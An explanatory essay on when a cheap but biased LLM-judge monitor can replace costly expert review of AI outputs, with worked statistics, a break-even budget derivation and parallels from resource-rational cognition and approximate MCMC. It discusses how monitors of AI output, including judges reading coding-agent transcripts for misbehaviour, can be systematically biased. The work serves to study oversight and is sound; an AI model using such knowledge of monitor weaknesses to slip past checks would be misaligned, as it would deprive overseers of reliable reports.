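# When a cheap, biased monitor can replace costly, unbiased review

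## Cheap monitors, costly reviewers and what bias means

Organisations that run AI systems at scale have to check their output, but they can seldom afford to have a qualified person read all of it. They can pay someone qualified to read a small sample, or they can run an automated check on everything and accept that it makes mistakes, many of them consistently in the same direction. Epidemiologists have long faced a similar choice between a quick screening test and a slow, reliable diagnosis.

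The automated check is often an LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) prompted or trained to rate, compare or flag the outputs of AI systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes two common forms. In preference evaluation, the judge receives several outputs together and picks the best one. In accuracy evaluation, it grades each output alone against a rubric or an answer key. A monitor that flags bad outputs is doing accuracy evaluation.

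According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), developers use such judges for large benchmarks, quick comparisons between versions and continuous monitoring. Some also have a model read the transcripts of coding agents for signs of misbehaviour. Luo and Gao (2026) report in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* that judges at Meta grade live conversations between customers and the agents that answer for merchants. In the survey behind *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 52% of deployed agent systems used LLM judges, but 74% used human checks, and 39% used both. These percentages are rough because they cover only 31 systems, but *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) similarly finds that practitioners still rely heavily on human judgment, though they want automated evaluation.

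Teams don't use more human judgment because it is expensive and slow. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives the example of clinical summaries, where a reviewer needs medical training to tell whether a text is adequate. *Measuring Agents in Production* describes teams in regulated fields that spent months collecting and labelling data because no public test set existed. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, put the cost of a human judgment at $5 and that of an LLM judgment at a cent or less. At $5 each, human review of 10,000 outputs costs $50,000, and a team that revises its model every few weeks would pay that again each time.

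### The worked example

Suppose an AI service produces a long stream of outputs, of which 10% are bad, but the overseer does not know that figure. An expert review costs $20 and, for simplicity, we assume it is always right, though real experts make mistakes. An LLM judge costs $0.02 per output. It flags 90% of the bad outputs (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the good ones (its specificity). The overseer has $2,000, enough for 100 expert reviews or 100,000 checks by the judge.

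The price gap is wider than the one Saha and colleagues assume, 1,000 to 1 against 500 to 1, though an expert costs more than an ordinary annotator. The judge's accuracy is on the generous side. A common summary adds sensitivity and specificity and subtracts one, so that a perfect check scores 1 and a check that carries no information scores 0. The judge in the example scores 0.85. Luo and Gao measured 0.55 and 0.69 on their two headline metrics, and that was after repeated rounds of auditing and repair. (Papers on LLM judges often treat "correct" as the positive class, which swaps the two terms: their sensitivity is then the specificity used here.)

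The overseer might be paying for one of two things. The first is an estimate of the rate at which the service produces bad outputs, which is needed to compare two versions of a model or to decide whether the service is fit to run at all. The second is a decision about whether to release or hold back each output. Meta's system does both, in different ways. Judges can produce the headline rates while people audit a sample for drift. To label a single sampled conversation, a judge and a human reviewer work independently, and if they disagree, a second reviewer decides the label.

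### Estimating the rate

The expert will find ten bad outputs on average in a random sample of 100, so the average estimate is 10%, which is the true rate. The bias of an estimate is the difference between its average and the quantity it is meant to measure, so the expert's estimate has zero bias.

A given hundred outputs may contain six bad ones, or fifteen. Variance measures this scatter as the average squared distance of an estimate from its own average. For a proportion it equals p(1 − p)/n, where p is the rate and n is the number of cases, so here it is 0.10 × 0.90 / 100 = 0.0009. Its square root, 0.03, is the standard error. The expert's estimate is typically off by about 3 percentage points, and it falls between 4% and 16% about 95% of the time.

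A reviewer who never errs still gives an uncertain answer. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that this uncertainty comes entirely from which outputs happened to enter the sample, not from the labels.

The judge has the reverse trouble. It flags 90% of the bad outputs, which make up 10% of the stream, and 5% of the good outputs, which make up the other 90%:

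0.90 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.090 + 0.045 = 0.135

The judge flags 13.5% of outputs. If the overseer takes that as the rate of bad outputs, the estimate has a bias of +3.5 points, because false alarms add 4.5 points and missed cases subtract 1. Random error is small by comparison, with a standard error of only 0.11 points over 100,000 checks.

Statisticians use the mean squared error to compare an estimate that is off on average with one that varies widely. It is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, and it equals the squared bias plus the variance.

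| With $2,000 | Expert review | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs checked | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average estimate | 10% | 13.5% |
| Bias (points) | 0 | +3.5 |
| Standard error (points) | 3.0 | 0.11 |
| Mean squared error (squared points) | 9.0 | 12.3 |

By this measure, the hundred expert reviews are slightly better at $2,000, but a different budget can reverse the order. Even at $2,000, the expert's estimate is by chance further from 10% than the judge's in about one sample out of four.

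The expert's error is also easier for an overseer to see than the judge's. Anyone can compute from the sample size that the expert's estimate has a margin of about 6 points either way. The judge's estimate has a margin of only 0.2 points, and an overseer who took that at face value would confidently and wrongly conclude that between 13.3% and 13.7% of outputs are bad. Lee and colleagues simulated this with a somewhat worse judge and 1,000 test cases per run. They computed ordinary 95% confidence intervals from the raw verdicts and found that, except at a few values of the true rate, the intervals almost never contained it. Fiedler describes reporting raw judge rates, without correction or interval, as common practice.

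### Deciding each output

Out of every 100,000 outputs, 10,000 are bad. The judge catches 9,000 of them and misses 1,000. It also flags 4,500 of the 90,000 good ones. So a third of the outputs it flags are good, while only about 1.2% of those it passes are bad.

For the same $2,000, the expert judges 100 outputs without error, finds about ten bad ones, and leaves the other 99,900 unexamined. If the 100 are chosen at random, we can use them to estimate the rate of bad outputs in the whole stream, but not to tell whether a particular unexamined output is bad. Having experts review all 100,000 would cost $2 million.

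At this budget, the monitor gives a worse estimate of the rate than the reviewers do, but it is the only one of the two that can screen the stream. Whether it screens well enough depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

Low bias in the rate doesn't guarantee good decisions about individual outputs, either. Lee and colleagues' formula for the raw judge score implies that, for any judge that makes both misses and false flags, there is one true rate at which the two cancel. For the judge in the example, that rate is one third. If a third of the outputs were bad, the judge would miss bad outputs amounting to 3.3% of the total and wrongly flag another 3.3%. Its flag rate would match the true rate exactly, but it would still get one output in fifteen wrong.

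### Why repeating the check does not help

If the overseer spent ten times as much and ran the judge on a million outputs, the standard error would fall from 0.11 to 0.03 percentage points. The average would stay at 13.5%, because the new checks have the same miss rate and false-alarm rate as the old ones, so adding them reduces random error but not bias.

Another popular approach is to run the judge several times on the same output, since an LLM can return different verdicts on identical input. Saha and colleagues designed a method that gives more repetitions to the outputs whose scores vary most. They model each score as the true quality plus noise that averages zero. If that holds, the average of repeated scores converges on the true quality, but this assumes that the judge is unbiased.

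Measurements of actual judges suggest that bias should not be left out of the comparison. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit of essay scoring, found that nine of twelve judges were reliable enough after one reading and the other three after two. Random variation was therefore little of the problem, and the main problem was accuracy. The best judge's error was smaller than the typical gap between two trained human raters on only one of four essay sets. Each judge's scores were consistently off in its own direction, and in the paper's phrase "replication sharpens a biased estimate". *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) makes the same distinction between random variation and bias for preference evaluation, where a judge may favour whichever answer comes first. Averaging repeated trials does not stop that preference from skewing the majority result.

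In principle, majority voting could reduce bias as well as noise, but how much depends on how independent the judge's errors are from one run to the next. If the errors in the example were fully independent, a majority of three runs would raise the judge's sensitivity from 90% to 97.2% and its specificity from 95% to 99.3%. The flag rate would drop to 10.4%, and nearly all the bias would be gone. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation between repeated votes of the same judge on LLMBar, a benchmark for judges. It was 0.94 to 0.97 for models of the Qwen3 family and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models, where 1 would mean that every further vote repeats the first. With correlations like the Qwen3 figures, three votes add little to one. The worked example assumes the extreme case, in which the judge always returns the same verdict on the same output.

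Using different judges helps somewhat more, but less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the test items; if their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that a different set of ten judges was equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Because models can share a mistake, agreement among judges is weaker evidence of correctness than it appears.

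An overseer can measure a judge's variance without human involvement, by running the judge repeatedly and looking at the spread of its verdicts, but measuring its bias requires at least some costly human verdicts. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) handles the two in separate phases. The first tests the judge's consistency without any human reference, and the second uses one to examine how the judge's verdicts differ from people's.

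### Unbiased relative to what

A monitor's bias is its difference from the target judgment, the verdict the overseer wants to know, so bias is undefined until that target is specified. In the worked example, the target is the expert's verdict by stipulation. Lee and colleagues likewise explicitly treat human evaluation as the truth, and assume that reviewers either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. Kim takes expert ratings as the gold standard for "some well defined construct", so this approach depends on defining the construct well.

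Whether a monitor is biased depends on what counts as a bad output, which can be hard to define. Suppose a shop's customer asks an AI agent about delivery times and gets no useful answer because the merchant never supplied them. A judge that flags the conversation is right if the target is whether the customer got what they needed, but raises a false alarm if the target is whether the model made a mistake. Luo and Gao kept running into this problem. Their specification separates model failures from gaps in the merchant's data because different people have to fix them, and they insist on defining the target before anyone builds a judge. In the worked example, an overseer whose stricter standard counted 13.5% of outputs as bad could correctly call the same flag rate unbiased.

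The word "bias" also has a narrower meaning. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) offers guarantees that limit the influence of measurable bias patterns, but it makes no claim about absolute accuracy. A judge could satisfy such a guarantee and still flag 13.5% of outputs when 10% are bad.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if fallible annotators supply the reference verdicts and the overseer treats their labels as the truth, the judge's measured sensitivity and false-alarm rate describe its agreement with those annotators. The 90% and 95% in the example would then be agreement rates, and the 3.5 points would be the judge's distance from the annotators' average verdict, which may itself differ from the one the overseer wanted.

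## Resource-rational models of accepting bias to save effort

Cognitive scientists have studied how a single mind trades bias against effort. People's estimates often err in a consistent direction. In anchoring, for example, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people who have just thought about a number give estimates that lean towards it, even if the number is irrelevant. Psychologists have usually taken such errors as evidence that human reasoning is irrational. Some now reply that leaving an error uncorrected can be rational if correcting it would take more time and effort than the improvement is worth.

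A way of thinking is resource-rational if it is the best one available to an agent after accounting for the time and effort that thinking takes. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, present a research method built on this idea. The modeller first states the problem a person has to solve and the answer that an agent with unlimited resources would reach. The modeller then makes assumptions about which mental operations are available and how much time and effort each takes, derives the procedure that best balances results against time and effort, and compares its output with what people do. If the two differ, the modeller revises the assumptions and tries again. Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, gives the stopping rule behind such models: an agent should keep thinking until the gain in accuracy no longer justifies the added time and effort.

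In resource-rational models, bias is the distance between a person's average answer and a target, which is the answer the same person would reach from the same knowledge with unlimited time, so errors due only to missing knowledge don't count. The target comes from the posterior distribution, the probabilities that result when the person combines earlier beliefs with new evidence by Bayes' rule.

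### A chain of small adjustments

*Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* (Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman) applies the method to questions such as how long Mars takes to orbit the sun. Few people know the answer (687 days), but many know that the Earth takes 365 days and that Mars is further out. People start from 365, the anchor, and adjust upwards, but on average they stop too soon.

The model represents this adjusting with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which statisticians use to draw samples from distributions they cannot compute directly. Each step has two parts:

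1. The algorithm proposes a random change to the current estimate, up or down, with small changes more likely than large ones.
2. If the new value is more plausible than the old one, given what the person knows, the estimate moves there. If it is less plausible, the estimate moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the two plausibilities. A value half as plausible as the current one has a 50% chance.

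The chain sometimes has to move to a less plausible value, because otherwise the estimate would climb to the most plausible value and stay there. These moves let the chain eventually visit every value in proportion to its posterior probability, wherever it started. Until then, its values are biased towards the anchor. Statisticians call this early stretch the burn-in and discard its values, and traditional advice is to run such chains for thousands of steps. Lieder and colleagues ask when someone in a hurry should stop during the burn-in and use the biased value.

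The bias after i steps is the distance between the posterior mean and the average estimate we would get by running the chain many times from the same anchor. Under mild conditions this bias is at most M·r^i, where M is the limit on the bias at the start and r, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that limit that remains after each step. In simulations that started one to five standard deviations from the posterior mean, the bias shrank geometrically every time.

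Because the bias decays geometrically, each step removes less of it than the one before. With r = 0.8, the first step removes 20% of the original bias. After nine steps 13% of the original remains, and the tenth step removes a fifth of that, or about 2.7% of the original.

### When to stop

Let c be the cost of a step, measured in the same units as the error. If we treat the limit M·r^i as the actual bias, the total cost of an estimate after i steps is

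M·r^i + c·i

The first term falls quickly and then flattens out, while the second rises steadily. The total is lowest where one more step would reduce the bias by just what the step costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

M·r^i·log(1/r) = c

where log is the natural logarithm. Solving for i gives the best number of steps, and putting that back into M·r^i gives the bias that remains:

i* = log(c / (M·log(1/r))) / log r

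b* = c / log(1/r)

If c = 0.01 (so a hundred steps count as much as one unit of error), r = 0.8 and M = 3, then log(1/r) is 0.223, the best number of steps is 18.8, and the remaining bias is 0.045.

| Steps | Remaining bias | Cost of the steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 | 0.00 | 3.000 |
| 5 | 0.983 | 0.05 | 1.033 |
| 10 | 0.322 | 0.10 | 0.422 |
| 15 | 0.106 | 0.15 | 0.256 |
| 19 | 0.043 | 0.19 | 0.233 |
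| 25 | 0.011 | 0.25 | 0.261 |
| 40 | 0.0004 | 0.40 | 0.400 |

The nineteenth step removes 0.0108 of bias and takes 0.01 of effort, so it is just worth taking. The twentieth would remove only 0.0086 for the same effort. An agent who took forty steps would have almost no bias, but the sum of its bias and effort would be more than 70% higher than if it had stopped at nineteen.

The paper's printed formula for i* differs from this one because it multiplies one logarithm by an extra M. With the numbers above, the printed formula gives 15.2 steps and a remaining bias of 0.10, more than twice what the paper's next equation allows. That equation, for the remaining bias, agrees with the derivation here.

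M does not appear in the formula for b*, so if the starting bias were 6 instead of 3, the agent would take 22 steps and stop at the same 0.045. A worse anchor takes more effort to correct but doesn't increase the final bias. The exception is an anchor already within c/log(1/r) of the target, where even the first step isn't worth the effort.

The agent's remaining bias depends on the cost of a step and the speed of convergence. If steps cost ten times as much, the agent takes about 8.5 steps and tolerates ten times the bias. If each step leaves 90% of the bias in place instead of 80%, the agent takes 33 steps and still ends up with a bias of 0.095, about double. Lieder and colleagues infer that a rational mind is likely to be biased on hard problems, where convergence is slow. They showed this only for a simple one-dimensional problem with a known exact answer, and they say that harder cases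 remain to be tested.

The derivation simplifies the paper's error cost, which is the distance between an estimate and the true value. That distance includes random scatter as well as bias, and it never falls to zero, however long the chain runs. The excess over its minimum shrinks geometrically, so the same reasoning applies, but the formulas are exact only if the limit is tight. In the paper's simulations, the best number of steps was about ten or fewer over a wide range of costs, roughly a hundredth of the conventional recommendation. The simulations also suggested that bias rarely matters in yes-or-no predictions unless it pushes a probability across 50%.

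An agent using these formulas needs M to compute i*, but if it knew exactly how far off the anchor was, and in which direction, it could simply correct the anchor. Lieder and colleagues suggest that an agent might work from a rough estimate of its initial bias, and that people may know when to stop because of evolution and learning. Lieder and Griffiths likewise say that a resource-rational agent would choose its computations by a good heuristic and need not solve the stopping problem perfectly.

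### The fit to people's estimates

To test the model, Lieder and colleagues used data from an experiment that Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich published in 2006. In it, 54 people estimated six quantities, including the orbit of Mars and the freezing point of vodka. Epley and Gilovich chose quantities that people would not know but that would bring to mind a related number, or anchor, such as water's freezing point of 32°F for vodka. A second group gave a plausible range for each quantity. If people answered without bias, the average estimate should fall in the middle of that range. On most questions, it fell closer to the anchor.

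The modellers gave each quantity a bell-shaped posterior centred on the true value and as wide as the plausible range. They started the chain at the anchor and fitted one parameter, the penalty for a step relative to a unit of error. The model's adjustments correlated with people's at r = 0.95 and fell short on the same questions, which were all but one.

However, the high correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds because it covers only six questions. The modellers fitted the cost to the same answers they used to test the model. They also centred each posterior on the true value, which assumes that people would get the right answer on average if they thought for long enough. The paper notes that Epley and Gilovich reported no standard errors, which ruled out a proper statistical test.

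In another of Epley and Gilovich's experiments, some participants had to keep an eight-letter string in memory while they made their estimates, and their answers stayed closer to the anchors. This allows a more demanding check of the fitted parameter. If it measures the cost of a step, it should be higher for the participants who were also remembering letters. It was 0.31 for them and 0.18 for the others.

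Lieder and colleagues called for experiments to test whether people's trade-offs are close to optimal. *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) reports such an experiment. If anchoring comes from a rational use of time, people should adjust less when time costs more relative to error. The experimenters designed an estimation task that controlled what participants knew, varied the cost of time separately from the cost of error, and let people refine an answer for as long as they liked. They concluded that anchoring might reflect rational use of limited time rather than irrationality. This is better evidence than the fit to the six questions because the experimenters set the costs themselves instead of inferring them from the answers. But people can respond to costs in the right direction and still stop too early or too late.

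### Deciding from one sample

In the anchoring model, a person stops before the chain has produced even one unbiased sample. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) had instead assumed that people can draw perfect samples from the posterior, and asked how many they should draw. Such samples are unbiased, so drawing only a few adds variance but no bias.

A mismatch in earlier experiments motivated this work. When people are asked how long a cake will bake in total if it has been in the oven for 45 minutes, their median answer is close to the best Bayesian prediction. But individual answers vary about as widely as real baking times, as if each person had thought of one cake and reported its time.

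Vul and colleagues study a choice between two actions. Given all the evidence, the better action is right with probability p. An ideal agent always chooses it. A sampling agent samples k possible states of the world and picks the action that is right in most of them. If p is 0.7, the ideal agent is right 70% of the time, compared with 58% for an agent that takes one sample and 61% for an agent that takes three.

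The ideal agent is right 75% of the time, averaged over all values of p from 0.5 to 1. Guessing gives 50%, one sample gives 66.7% and three give 70%. The first sample therefore provides two thirds of the improvement over guessing that unlimited thought could provide. A few samples aren't enough to estimate p precisely (Bernoulli thought that "moral certainty" about a probability took more than 25,000 observations), but an agent only has to know which action is better.

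The best number of samples depends on how long acting takes relative to sampling. Suppose that acting takes five seconds, a sample takes one second, and an agent gains a dollar for each right choice and loses a dollar for each wrong one. In ten minutes, an agent that takes one sample per decision makes 100 decisions and can expect to gain about $33. An agent that takes three samples makes a larger share of its decisions correctly, but it makes only 75 and can expect to gain $30. Three samples become the better choice once an action takes more than nine times as long as a sample. This agrees with the paper's finding that, when gains and losses are equal, a single sample is best if the ratio of action time to sample time is below ten.

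The result holds under several variations. Agents that stop early when the samples agree draw about as many on average. With up to 32 options, one sample is still best over a wide range of sampling times, though the best number rises faster as each sample takes less time. For continuous quantities, extra samples are worthwhile only when the task is moderately difficult. Vul and colleagues compare this with throwing a paper ball into a bin, where aiming is worth the time from across the room, but not from an inch above the bin or from the top of the Empire State Building.

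The theory predicts that people will think harder when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues tested this on 25 published studies in which participants repeatedly bet on one of two outcomes. Always betting on the more frequent outcome is the best strategy, but people often bet on each outcome about as often as it occurs, as an agent with one sample would. The researchers used the betting patterns to estimate an effective number of samples for each study. This number was higher where there was more to gain from betting well, with a correlation of 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). The studies also differed in other ways, so the stakes alone may not explain the link.

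### Choosing a bias on purpose

Decisions based on only a few samples are unreliable when a rare outcome is catastrophic. Vul and colleagues noted this problem in their own account, using the example of Russian roulette, where someone who imagines one or two outcomes may never think of the chamber with the bullet. They suggested that people might sample high-stakes outcomes more often than their probability warrants.

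Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths, in *The high availability of extreme events serves resource-rational decision-making*, worked this suggestion out. They assign a utility of 1 to surviving the game, for the thrill and the status, and minus a billion to dying. An agent who samples outcomes at their true probabilities has an unbiased estimate of the expected utility, but needs 51 samples to refuse the game 99.99% of the time. If the chance of disaster is one in a million, an even chance of considering it at all takes about 693,000 samples. (The paper's figure of almost 700 million does not follow from its own assumptions.)

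The alternative is to sample each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by the size of its utility. In Russian roulette, death has a one-in-six probability, but its utility is a billion times larger in size than that of surviving, so nearly every sample is a death and one sample is enough for the agent to refuse to play. The one-in-a-million disaster comes up in more than 99.8% of samples. To offset this oversampling, the agent then weights each sampled outcome by one divided by the size of its utility.

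With few samples, the offset is incomplete and the estimate stays biased. The true expected utility of the roulette game is about minus 167 million, but a single sample of death gives an estimate of minus a billion, which is six times too pessimistic. The agent still correctly declines to play. An agent that drew one unbiased sample would estimate the game's value correctly on average, but it would agree to play five times out of six.

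The justification for the scheme is based on mean squared error. As the number of samples grows, squared bias falls faster than variance, so the goal is to find the sampling rule with the least variance and accept the bias that comes with it. This reason for tolerating bias differs from the one in the anchoring model, where bias remains because a person stops early and more steps would remove it. Here the agent chooses a biased procedure from the start because the unbiased one varies too much with the number of samples the agent can take.

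These samples distort how common events seem, so if people reuse them to judge frequencies, they should overestimate extreme events the most. To test this, the researchers recruited 100 people online and excluded 17 who failed attention checks. The remaining 83 estimated how many of 1,000 American adults had experienced each of 37 events in 2013, from headaches to homicide, and rated how extreme each event was. On average, they overestimated all the lethal events, 23 of the 30 stressful ones and none of the mundane ones. The more extreme an event, the more they overestimated it, with a rank correlation of 0.53. They overestimated murder by a factor of 972 and headaches by 6%, though the difference for headaches was not statistically significant.

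Extreme events are also rare, and the paper acknowledges that its experiment could not separate the effects of extremity and rarity. Rarity alone could produce much of the pattern. If something happens to one adult in 20,000, a person who answers "one in a thousand" has overestimated it twentyfold, whether or not it is frightening. The theory has some other support, because it also accounts for known inconsistencies in how people take risks. For instance, it predicts that the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance, since a jackpot and a ruinous loss are both extreme and so come to mind too often.

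### Whether samples are the right unit of cost

These models measure thinking in steps or samples, but nobody has observed either in the brain. A person has limited time, memory and energy, and it isn't obvious how many samples someone can take in a second of thought. Vul and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that an action takes about ten times as long as a sample, since most trials in experiments last a few seconds and considering a hypothesis may take a few tenths of a second. They add, "This is speculation." They also say that a perfect sample may require a great deal of computation, including a full burn-in, so it is hardly an elementary unit.

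They reply that a mistake here would probably strengthen their conclusion. If samples also take effort or energy, or if the world changes while a person deliberates, the best number of samples is even lower. This supports the claim that few samples are enough, but it doesn't help anyone check whether people take the right number, because that requires knowing how much time, effort and energy each sample takes.

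The anchoring model has a similar difficulty, because a chain that takes larger steps may need fewer of them. Lieder and colleagues fixed the typical step at 10 units for all six of Epley and Gilovich's questions, whether the unit was a day or a degree, and used one cost ratio throughout. The fitted cost of a step depends on such choices. A later version, which also estimated the step size, put the cost of a step in the letter-string experiment at 4.58% of the cost of error for busy participants and 0.003% for the others. In both versions a step has a higher cost for busy participants, but the difference is less than twofold in the earlier version and more than a thousandfold in the later one.

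### Whether any bias can be made to look optimal

The formula b* = c/log(1/r) can be solved for c, so any bias a person shows is optimal at some cost per step. With r = 0.8, a bias of 0.045 is optimal if a step costs 0.01, and a bias of 0.5 is optimal if it costs 0.11. A single observed bias therefore cannot count against the theory if the modeller is free to choose the cost. Lieder and colleagues present this reversibility as an advantage because it lets researchers start from a mental process and find constraints under which it would be rational. This helps generate hypotheses about the constraints, but it does not test whether the process is rational.

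The theory can be shown to be wrong when the same cost has to explain several results. In the anchoring model, one cost had to fit six questions, and it had to rise when participants were busy. The 2017 experiment went further because the experimenters set the costs of time and error themselves. In their reply to critics, Lieder and Griffiths agree that measuring people's constraints directly would give better estimates of how close they come to the optimum. They also concede that the methodological obstacles to testing such claims remain.

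Limited effort can explain why someone stops short of the right answer, but it does not easily explain why someone moves away from it, however heavily a model weighs effort. When people lift a large and a small object of equal weight, the small one feels heavier, even though their experience that large things usually weigh more should pull the judgment the other way. Similarly, some people who accept evidence against a cherished belief end up holding that belief more firmly.

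### Whether people approximate Bayesian inference at all

Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei argued in 2008 that a model that needs only two samples per person to match the data is no longer Bayesian in any useful sense. They wrote that they would have accepted it as an approximation if it had needed twenty. Vul and colleagues answer that two samples approximate the posterior badly but can still lead to nearly ideal decisions, and that an agent with little time should be judged by how good its decisions are.

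Sampling is also hard to distinguish from ignorance. When one person guesses the price of a diamond ring several times, the guesses vary much less than actual prices do. That person may be reusing a few samples from an accurate set of beliefs, or may have narrow and mistaken beliefs. Vul and colleagues admit that such data cannot distinguish the two explanations. They favour reuse because repeated guesses differ more as time passes and in people with poorer working memory, which suggests that the guesses are similar because people remember their earlier ones.

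Davis accepts that resources are limited but doubts that approximating Bayes is the best way to use them. For many common inference problems, even an approximate answer of a fixed accuracy takes an infeasible amount of computation. In some cases, a simple rule that doesn't approximate Bayesian inference does better with the same resources. Davis adds that people may also choose how to represent a problem, whereas most of these models fix the representation and optimise the procedure.

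This limits what the stopping formula can establish. It finds the best place to stop within one algorithm, and an agent who stops there is resource-rational only if no other algorithm would have done better for the same effort. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that their solution had yet to be compared with alternatives. They argue that it generalizes because geometric convergence also holds for many complex problems. Any procedure whose early steps remove most of the error will reach a point where further work isn't worth it. Stopping early would therefore still make sense with a different algorithm of this kind, though perhaps not after ten steps.

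### A method or a standard of rationality

Colombo (2020) finds resource-rational analysis convincing as a way to study the mind, but not as a standard for judging whether people are rational. Its proponents have been inconsistent about which use they intend. Lieder (2020), in a summary of his dissertation, claims to refute the predominant view of what anchoring and availability biases show about human judgment. In reply to critics, Lieder and Griffiths say they are offering a method for understanding somewhat suboptimal minds, not arguing that people are resource-rational.

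The algebra of stopping holds under any of these interpretations. If the cost of a step and the rate at which it removes bias are known, continuing until no bias remains is a mistake, whether or not the decision-maker is a person. Psychologists have to infer those quantities from behaviour, whereas an overseer can find the price of a check on an invoice. However, running an LLM judge again does not reduce its bias, as adding a step to the chain would.

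## The budget at which a biased check beats an unbiased one

Running the judge for longer does not help, so an overseer has to choose between a biased check and an unbiased one. Which one gives the better estimate depends on the budget.

### Deriving the break-even budget

Suppose the overseer wants to know the rate of bad outputs and spends a budget B on one kind of check. If an expert review costs C, the budget buys B/C reviews. Let σ² be the variance of a single expert verdict. The mean squared error of the expert's estimate is σ² divided by the number of reviews:

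expert error = σ²C/B

The judge costs c per output, and a single verdict of the judge has variance s². Its estimate also has random error, plus the square of its bias b:

judge error = b² + s²c/B

As B grows, the expert's error falls towards zero, but the judge's error never falls below b². Setting the two equal and solving for B gives the break-even budget:

B* = (σ²C − s²c)/b²

In the worked example, σ² is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, s² is 0.135 × 0.865 = 0.117 and b is 0.035. The break-even budget is therefore (1.8 − 0.002)/0.001225, or about $1,467, which pays for 73 expert reviews. Below that budget, the judge gives the better estimate. The overseer had $2,000, which is more than the break-even budget, so the hundred reviews gave a slightly better estimate than the judge.

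| Budget | Expert reviews | Expert's mean squared error (squared points) | Judge's mean squared error (squared points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 10 | 90.0 | 12.4 |
| $500 | 25 | 36.0 | 12.3 |
| $1,000 | 50 | 18.0 | 12.3 |
| $1,467 | 73 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| $2,000 | 100 | 9.0 | 12.3 |
| $10,000 | 500 | 1.8 | 12.3 |

### What moves it

The bias has the largest effect on the break-even budget because the formula squares it. Halving the bias to 1.75 points quadruples the budget to about $5,870, or 293 reviews. Doubling the bias to 7 points reduces the budget to $367, or 18 reviews.

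The judge's price hardly affects the break-even budget. A free judge would raise it by two dollars, to $1,469, and a judge that cost a dollar per output, fifty times the price in the example, would lower it only to $1,374. A team that wants to rely on its judge at larger budgets should therefore look for a less biased judge rather than a cheaper one. Price becomes decisive only when it is close to the expert's. Above $15.41 per output, the judge in the example would do worse than the expert at every budget.

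If we ignore the judge's small random error, the break-even point is σ²/b² expert reviews, which is 73 regardless of what a review costs. The judge therefore has the advantage on budgets up to about $365 if a review costs $5, and up to about $7,345 if it costs $100.

The break-even point also depends on how we measure error. Mean squared error penalises large misses heavily, and a small expert sample sometimes misses by a lot, while the judge is always off by about 3.5 points. If we instead use the average distance from the truth, expert review becomes as accurate as the judge after about 47 reviews, or $940.

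*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison for a different task, estimating what share of a group would call an online comment toxic. One group member's answer is unbiased but very noisy, because each person can only answer yes or no. An LLM's direct estimate of the share is biased but varies little from one run to the next. The researchers used 120 comments and treated the average answer of at least 50 group members as the truth. One LLM estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five members' answers.

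Individual human verdicts on this task vary so much that if half the group would call a comment toxic, the average of four answers is typically off by 25 points. An LLM's estimate could match or beat that accuracy and still be far from the truth.

### The same trade-off in Markov chain Monte Carlo

Statisticians make a similar choice in Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the family of sampling methods that includes the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. To decide whether to accept a proposed move, the algorithm compares how well the old and new values explain every item in the data. With a billion items, that is a lot of computation for one yes-or-no decision. Korattikara, Chen and Welling (2013), in *Austerity in MCMC Land*, let the algorithm decide from part of the data:

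1. The algorithm draws a batch of about 500 items and computes how much better or worse the new value explains them, on average.
2. A statistical test estimates the probability that this batch gives the wrong decision. If the probability is below a tolerance ε, the algorithm accepts or rejects the move.
3. Otherwise, it adds another batch and tests again. If it gets through all the data, its decision is exact.

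A larger ε makes each step faster but produces more wrong decisions. The chain then settles into a slightly wrong distribution, and running it longer does not correct this. Setting ε to zero restores the exact algorithm.

Korattikara and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting bias. They measure the distance between two distributions as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to the same event. Let Δ be the largest error in the probability of accepting any move, and suppose that each exact step leaves at most a fraction η of the distance to the true distribution. The biased chain's long-run distribution is then at most Δ/(1 − η) from the true one. If Δ is 0.01 and η is 0.9, the limit is 0.1. If η is instead 0.99, the limit is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. They acknowledge that η is difficult to compute.

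To decide how much bias to accept at a given budget, which the theorem leaves open, Korattikara and colleagues split the error into squared bias and variance, as in the formula for the judge. The best ε is zero with unlimited computing time, but when time is limited, a small bias may be worth accepting because the faster chain collects more samples. They tested this on several problems, including one in which the algorithm separated four mixed sources of sound using 1.95 million data points. After about 6,400 seconds, the chain with ε = 0.1 had the lowest error, below that of the exact algorithm, and the chain with ε = 0.2 had stopped improving.

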